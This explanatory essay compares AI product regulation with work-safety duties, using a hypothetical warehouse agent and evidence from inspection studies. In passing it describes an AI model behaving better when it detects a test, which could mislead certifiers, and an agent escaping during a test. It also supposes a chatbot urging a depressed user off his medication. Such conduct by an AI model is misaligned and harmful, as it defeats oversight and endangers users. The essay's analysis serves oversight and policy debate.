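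If one person's mistake could start a robot while a colleague stood beside it, human error would be only part of the explanation. Somebody should also have asked why the work was arranged that way. A manufacturer can fit a switch that stops a robot when its cage opens, but installers sometimes have to work inside the cage with the power on. The firms on site then have to decide who may enter and who may start the robot.

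German law requires employers working at the same site to coordinate. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer explain that an outside contractor remains mainly responsible for its own staff, while the client answers for hazards from its working environment. They argue that a single risk assessment is often not enough for adaptive machines, because the risk can change while the contractor is there. An employer that modifies a machine may count as its manufacturer under EU machinery law and have to assess its conformity.

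A British case was much clearer because the business using the machine had made it more dangerous. In April 2017 a robotic packing arm crushed Andrew Tibbott to death while he was trying to clean a sensor on an automated bagging line at Deco-Pak, a garden supplies company. The Crown Prosecution Service found that people had deliberately disabled or bypassed the line's safety systems within weeks of its installation, more than two years before his death. Senior managers had received many warnings. A court fined the company £700,000 for corporate manslaughter and sent its owner to prison for five years for gross negligence manslaughter. No safety check before the sale could have prevented what the company did afterwards.

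### Who answers for the picker's injury?

To trace the warehouse injury through all three bodies of law, suppose the warehouse is in an EU country and the June update arrives in 2028, after the AI Act's employment rules have taken effect.

In May the supplier knows the most about the danger. Under the AI Act it should already have tested the agent with fast crews, and it must consider what the new version changes. The warehouse company knows that an update is coming and that its aisles are crowded, so work safety law requires it to consider whether its precautions are still adequate.

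A picker tears her shoulder in July. By then her employer should already be investigating, and Article 26 may require it to report the risk and suspend the agent. After receiving the report, the supplier must find out whether its other customers face the same danger and correct the agent if it breaches the Act. The supplier may not learn about the problem unless the employer reports it, and if the supplier ignores the report, the employer can protect only its own pickers.

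| Law | Who is answerable | For what | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Agent's supplier, as provider | Poor risk management, testing or instructions, or failing to correct a system that breaches the Act | Orders to correct, withdraw or recall the agent, and fines |
| AI Act | Warehouse company, as deployer | Ignoring instructions, weak oversight, or failing to report a risk and suspend use | Orders and fines |
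| AI Act | Developer of the underlying model | Failing to agree in writing on the help the supplier needs, or breaching the rules for general-purpose models | Fines and, for breaches of the model rules, orders |
| Product liability | Supplier | A defect in the June version that injured the picker | Compensation |
| Product liability | Model developer | A defect in its model that made the agent defective | Compensation, shared with the supplier |
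| Work safety law | Warehouse company | Failing to protect workers from the pace, deliveries and crowded aisles | Orders to change the work, and prosecution or fines |
| Work safety law with upstream duties, as in Britain and Australia | Supplier, if the agent counts as an article or plant | Unsafe design, or inadequate testing or information | Orders and prosecution |
| Workers' compensation | Employer's insurer or a public scheme | An injury at work, usually without proof of fault | Medical costs and part of lost wages |

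The picker may get money from the supplier or the compensation scheme even if no regulator acts. If the supplier and the model developer are both liable for the same damage, the EU's product liability directive lets her claim the full amount from either, so she doesn't have to work out how much of her shoulder injury came from the model and how much from the code around it. The supplier and developer can then settle their shares between themselves.

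Everyone could still escape liability. The supplier might show that the agent was reasonably safe, the company might show that it could not have known about the danger in time, and the model developer might show that its model worked as described. This is most likely to happen with the first injury after an update, before the company has reported a problem to the supplier.

### A customer, a cyclist and a chatbot user

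Suppose the pace set by the agent leads a tired picker to pack a bottle of drain cleaner badly, and it leaks and burns the customer who opens the parcel. In Britain or Australia, where the general duties extend beyond the workforce, an inspector could investigate how the company packs dangerous goods. The EU and American duties would not help the customer. She could claim against the agent's supplier if a defect in the agent caused her burns, although the link between the software and a badly packed bottle is indirect. A negligence claim against the warehouse company would be simpler. None of these safety laws would help her if the parcel were only late.

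A member of the public may be even further from the software. If the large afternoon deliveries make lorries queue across a cycle lane outside the warehouse and one hits a cyclist, Britain's section 3 could still apply, because the way the company receives goods is part of how it runs its business. The AI Act's high-risk rules would not apply if the company had bought a separate agent only to order stock. The cyclist could bring a product claim without being the agent's customer, but would have an easier claim against the lorry driver's insurer.

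The position is almost reversed for somebody who uses a chatbot at home. Suppose a man with severe depression talks to one every night and it encourages him to stop taking his medication. No employer organises these conversations, so there is no system of work to inspect. Britain's upstream duty concerns safety when people at work use an article, so it doesn't protect him at home, even if offices use the same chatbot. A prosecutor might charge the developer under section 3, since it runs the service as part of its business, but would have to persuade a court to extend a law about the risks of people's work far beyond factories and farms.

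The AI Act doesn't make him responsible either. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts people from deployer duties when their use is purely personal and non-professional. The exemption is sensible because he can't be expected to monitor the system that is harming him, but it leaves no one other than the provider with duties towards him under the Act. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not high-risk under the Act, so its provider may not face the strictest requirements either, though the rules on banned practices and general-purpose models can still apply.

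Product liability is his best route. The EU's new directive can cover his psychological harm wherever he used the chatbot. In the United States, *Garcia* suggests that a similar claim can at least get past a motion to dismiss. He would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that it made him worse, which may be difficult because he was already ill. A continuing duty on the developer as a firm could require it to look for conversations like his before anyone sues, and only the developer is in a position to do so.

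## Which approach has reduced harm in practice

Injuries fell by about 9% at Californian workplaces that were randomly chosen for safety inspections. This is some of the best evidence that enforcing work safety law protects people, although it tests the inspections more than the legal duty they enforce. Checking products before sale has also saved lives, but it failed to stop a certified French factory from selling breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Hardly any research has measured whether either approach reduces harm from AI.

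### What an inspection changes

It is hard to tell whether inspections reduce injuries, because inspectors often visit after a serious accident, when a workplace's injury rate is unusually high. The rate would probably fall even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the inspection's effect.

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. The inspected group went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and 26% lower injury costs. In a warehouse with 24 injuries a year, a 9.4% fall would mean about two fewer.

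Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers counted workers' compensation claims rather than injuries in employers' own logs because inspectors often make firms keep better records, which can make it look as if an inspection caused injuries. He also reported some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. The study found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or closed more often.

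The study was not quite a true experiment because the researchers didn't have the list from which California drew its random sample. They had to find comparable firms themselves, and may have included some that the agency had selected but never inspected. For this reason, a US Department of Labor review rated the evidence as moderate.

In a larger test, a federal programme used a lottery to choose which workplaces with very high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces. Injuries that kept people off work fell by 3% at the workplaces the lottery chose, or 4% at those that inspectors visited. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, calls the result suggestive rather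 than strong. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 injuries on average, or about $4,250 per injury prevented, excluding what employers spent on repairs and training.

The same researchers later published a higher figure in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023). They found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The difference may arise partly because some workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected anyway. Johnson and colleagues show that inspectors had visited 28% of the losers within four years, compared with 78% of the winners, which makes inspections look less effective than they are. But the lower figure comes from the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, so it would be wrong to quote only the 9%.

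Inspections can also reduce injuries at sites that inspectors don't visit. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* used the same lottery and found that inspecting one site reduced serious injuries by 2.2% at the same company's other sites over the following four years.

All these effects are modest, and few workplaces are inspected. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), by the same three researchers, reports that American agencies inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee. If the agencies inspected 1% at random each year, a workplace would be inspected about once a century on average. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing sites better. An agency that knew which warehouses had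 installed the June update could likewise inspect those first.

### Safety or paperwork?

American inspectors mostly enforce specific standards, such as rules on machine guards, and turn to the general duty clause when no standard covers a hazard. The Californian result could therefore support the kind of detailed rules that Britain chose to rely on less in 1974. It could also understate what work safety law achieves because, as Levine told Congress, his method doesn't measure the effect of knowing that an inspector might come, or of rules that employers obey regardless of inspections.

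Another California rule is much closer to a process duty. Since 1991 it has required employers to run an injury prevention programme, which includes looking for hazards, correcting them and training workers. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research institute, compared injury rates before and after inspections up to 2006. According to EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries*, injuries fell by 20% after inspectors cited a firm for breaking the programme's specific requirements. That is about one fewer injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees.

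The specific failings included not training workers and not surveying hazards. John Mendeloff, who led the research, told Insurance Journal (2012) that the improvement followed citations for failings like these, not citations for the general failure to have a written programme, which carried a $150 fine. An open-ended duty can therefore produce either safety or paperwork, depending largely on what the inspector asks for. At the warehouse, an inspector can find out whether anyone is able to slow the agent down by asking a supervisor to do it, whereas asking for the risk assessment may produce only a well-presented document.

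Inspectors didn't choose at random which firms to cite, so the 20% may include improvements that would have happened anyway. The study covered only some industries, and it found no evidence that California's rate of workplace deaths fell after the rule began.

Reviews of the wider research reach similarly qualified conclusions. A 2013 Cochrane review led by Christina Mischke found that inspections seem to reduce injuries in the long term, but rated the evidence as poor. A 2016 review led by Emile Tompa found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they end in penalties, and much less support for those that don't. A 2007 review led by Lynda Robson examined safety management systems, the formal cycles of planning and checking that many large firms use. Most results were favourable, but the studies were too few and too weak for the reviewers to recommend the systems or advise against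 them.

### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

Pollution researchers have tested management-based rules on a much larger scale. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, followed just over 31,000 factories across the country. Those subject to the planning laws cut toxic releases more than the others did and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes).

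This is encouraging because these laws didn't require factories to install specific equipment or meet specific pollution limits. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* found a similar benefit from state pollution prevention programmes, which reduced average releases by 11% to 15% among nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years.

But states chose whether to adopt the laws, and factories reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that closer monitoring may raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. The same doubt would apply if a warehouse reported its own picking rates.

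Some weaker schemes achieved very little. More than 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme in the late 1990s, but many of the improvements they reported had happened before it started. Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies deserve more use but aren't reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection. They also cite an estimate that the paperwork for a federal rule on chemical accidents takes managers close to 100,000 hours a year.

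### Deaths in Britain and Australia

In 1974, when Parliament passed the general duty, 651 employees died in accidents at work in Britain. In 2024/25, 124 workers died, even though that count includes self-employed people and far more people had jobs. Supporters of the 1974 Act often credit it with much of the fall.

However, deaths were already falling before 1974, and Britain has since closed its deep coal mines and lost much of its heavy industry. Moving workers out of dangerous jobs can lower the average death rate even if no workplace becomes safer. Suppose 40% of workers have jobs that kill six in every 100,000 a year, and the rest have jobs that kill 0.5. The average is 2.7. If the share in the more dangerous jobs drops to 10%, the average falls by 61%, to 1.05.

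Jobs moving out of dangerous industries can't explain the whole decline in British workplace deaths since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, because death rates also fell within industries such as construction. The Act probably helped, but nobody can say by how much. Machinery and emergency medicine improved over the same decades, and new European rules arrived. The Act also took effect across Great Britain at once, so researchers have no similar group of British workplaces without it to use as a comparison.

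Recent Australian figures seem to show the opposite. Campbell (2026), in *Workplace deaths hit highest level since 2012 as 222 workers killed*, reports that 222 workers died of injuries in 2025, up from 188 the year before. Some of the rise could be chance. The previous four years averaged about 191 deaths, and if deaths occurred independently at that rate, about one year in 65 would have 222 or more. Because a single crash can kill several people, large jumps are somewhat more common than that.

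Even if the rise is real, it doesn't show that process duties have failed. Most of Australia had the same general duty in 2024 and 2025, so the duty alone can't explain why the second year was worse. Safe Work Australia links part of the increase to busy construction sites that were short of skilled workers. The death rate has fallen by 15% since 2015, but that doesn't prove the duty works.

The count of work-related deaths for 2025 took months to settle. In February 2026 Build Australia's *Australian workplaces are becoming safer in 2026* (2026) reported 167 deaths and welcomed the decline. That early count missed a quarter of the deaths, even though deaths are the easiest injuries to notice. Safe Work Australia's *Work-related fatalities* notes that preliminary counts are usually lower than final ones, and that neither includes deaths from occupational disease.

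### Lighters, cars and breast implants

The American standard for disposable cigarette lighters is one of the clearest successes for checks before sale, and inspectors could not have achieved the same result by visiting homes. Since 1994, manufacturers have had to test new designs on panels of children under five, using a version that makes no flame, and at least 85% of the children must fail to work it. Researchers at the Consumer Product Safety Commission later estimated that the standard had reduced lighter fires started by children under five by 58%, using fires started by older children for comparison.

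The test worked because it measured almost exactly the thing that was dangerous, as a simulation with fast crews would for the warehouse agent.

Self-certification can work too. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, much as the AI Act will let the agent's supplier assess itself. The US road safety agency has estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Carmakers introduced some of these technologies before any rule required them, so the standards don't account for all the lives saved. But a government laboratory can check a carmaker's certification by buying a car and crashing it.

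Checks by an outside body can fail, as they did with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). In 2010 French officials discovered that PIP was using cheap industrial silicone in place of the gel it had declared. By then it had sold implants to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body responsible for assessing PIP's quality system, had visited the factory eight times in ten years and announced each visit beforehand.

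Schmitt had her implants removed and sued TÜV. She argued that TÜV could have caught PIP by examining the company's business records, making unannounced visits and testing the implants, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's top civil court asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a certifier.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general obligation to do any of the three things Schmitt listed. It had to take all necessary steps only if it had evidence that a device might not comply. Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but let national courts decide whether those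 people could claim compensation from notified bodies. A French court had already found TÜV liable in 2013, while German courts had not.

This rule is weak because a certifier who doesn't look hard is unlikely to find evidence. The EU addressed this problem in its 2017 law on medical devices, which requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The AI Act's assessment for employment systems involves no outside certifier, so any audit of the agent's supplier would have to come from a market surveillance authority.

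Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less until it ended. American researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on real roads. An AI model that behaves better when it detects a test could mislead a certifier in much the same way, even if its developer did not intend it.

There is less evidence on whether market surveillance, the checking of products already on sale, reduces harm. Authorities publish how many dangerous products they find, but that number doesn't measure how many injuries they prevented. It may rise because shops are selling more dangerous products or because officials are searching more thoroughly.

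### Who will do the checking?

In its work on high-hazard industries, the US National Academies advises regulators considering management-system rules to take account of their own ability to audit, inspect and enforce them. Regulators still have little ability to do this for AI under either approach.

| What has to be in place | Which approach needs it most | Position for AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
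| Inspectors who can question software as well as look at machinery | Process duty | New South Wales plans about 20 specialists in psychosocial hazards, whose work will include digital systems |
| Workers who know that a system has changed and can object | Process duty | Employers must consult them, but the supplier may not have told the employer what changed |
| Standards with a test that measures the danger | Product approach | The only harmonised standard for the AI Act covers quality management |
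| Competent certifiers who can arrive unannounced | Product approach | The Act doesn't require one for employment systems |
| Incident reports that reach somebody who can act on them | Both approaches, and duties on developers | Legal duties to report mostly cover grave events, which leaves out most strained backs |

Work safety regulators have a head start because they already have inspectors and legal powers, but they rarely use their strongest power, prosecution. Safe Work Australia counted 308 prosecutions in 2025, with an average penalty of A$147,985. Australian workers made about 147,200 serious compensation claims in 2024–25, each involving at least a week off work. The penalties work out to about A$310 per claim. Notices and insurance premiums add to the pressure on employers, but fines alone would give a company little reason to slow the pace of work.

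A workplace inspector needs technical skill mainly to check a company's claim that the agent has a safe limit. A product regulator needs that skill from the start because it has little to examine besides the product, but a few good engineers in one office could check a system that 400 warehouses use.

### How much of this applies to software?

There is almost no evidence on whether either kind of law reduces harm from AI. The AI Act's employment rules and the new duties in New South Wales are too recent to have produced evidence. No published study seems to have compared injuries at workplaces where inspectors did and didn't enforce the older general duties against software.

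Medicine provides a little more evidence, because the US Food and Drug Administration has been authorising AI-enabled devices for years. Researchers who examined 950 of these devices in 2025 found that 60 had been recalled at least once, many within a year of authorisation. This suggests that checks before sale missed some problems and that monitoring afterwards found them. Recall counts don't show how many patients the checks or the monitoring protected, since a device with no recalls may be safe or may have faults that its users didn't notice or report.

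The findings of the inspection studies should apply fairly well to the warehouse. An agent that sets a punishing pace causes ordinary strains and collisions, and inspectors already know the remedies, such as clearing aisles or adding staff. The benefit may not last as long, because an update could undo a change to the picking rate the next month, while a new machine guard can stay in place for years.

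Software also strengthens the product approach because a correction to an AI agent reaches every customer, although a mistake does too. By comparison, inspecting one American site reduced serious injuries at its sister sites by only 2.2%.

Many of the harms people fear from AI, such as discriminatory rosters and stolen databases, don't appear in injury records. Psychological harm sometimes does, through compensation claims. Campbell reports that serious Australian claims for mental health conditions have risen by 169% since 2014–15, and that work pressure is one of the leading causes. Some of the increase may reflect greater willingness to claim, and nobody has worked out how much, if any, comes from software.

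Injury rates are even less useful for judging the risk of disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken its falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its refining processes were safe. An AI developer could likewise have an excellent record of everyday safety and still be badly prepared for an agent that escapes during a test. The California and federal lottery studies can't show whether duties on frontier developers would prevent that kind of event, because it is too rare for them to measure.

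A government could find out fairly cheaply whether inspecting scheduling software reduces ordinary workplace injuries. Suppose a regulator inspected the software at randomly chosen warehouses, and this reduced injuries by 9% from a normal 24 per warehouse a year. If chance were the only other source of variation, a study would need to follow about 80 inspected warehouses and 80 uninspected ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Real warehouses also differ in other ways, so a careful researcher would want several hundred. New South Wales could choose warehouses at random for its first round of inspections when the new duties begin.
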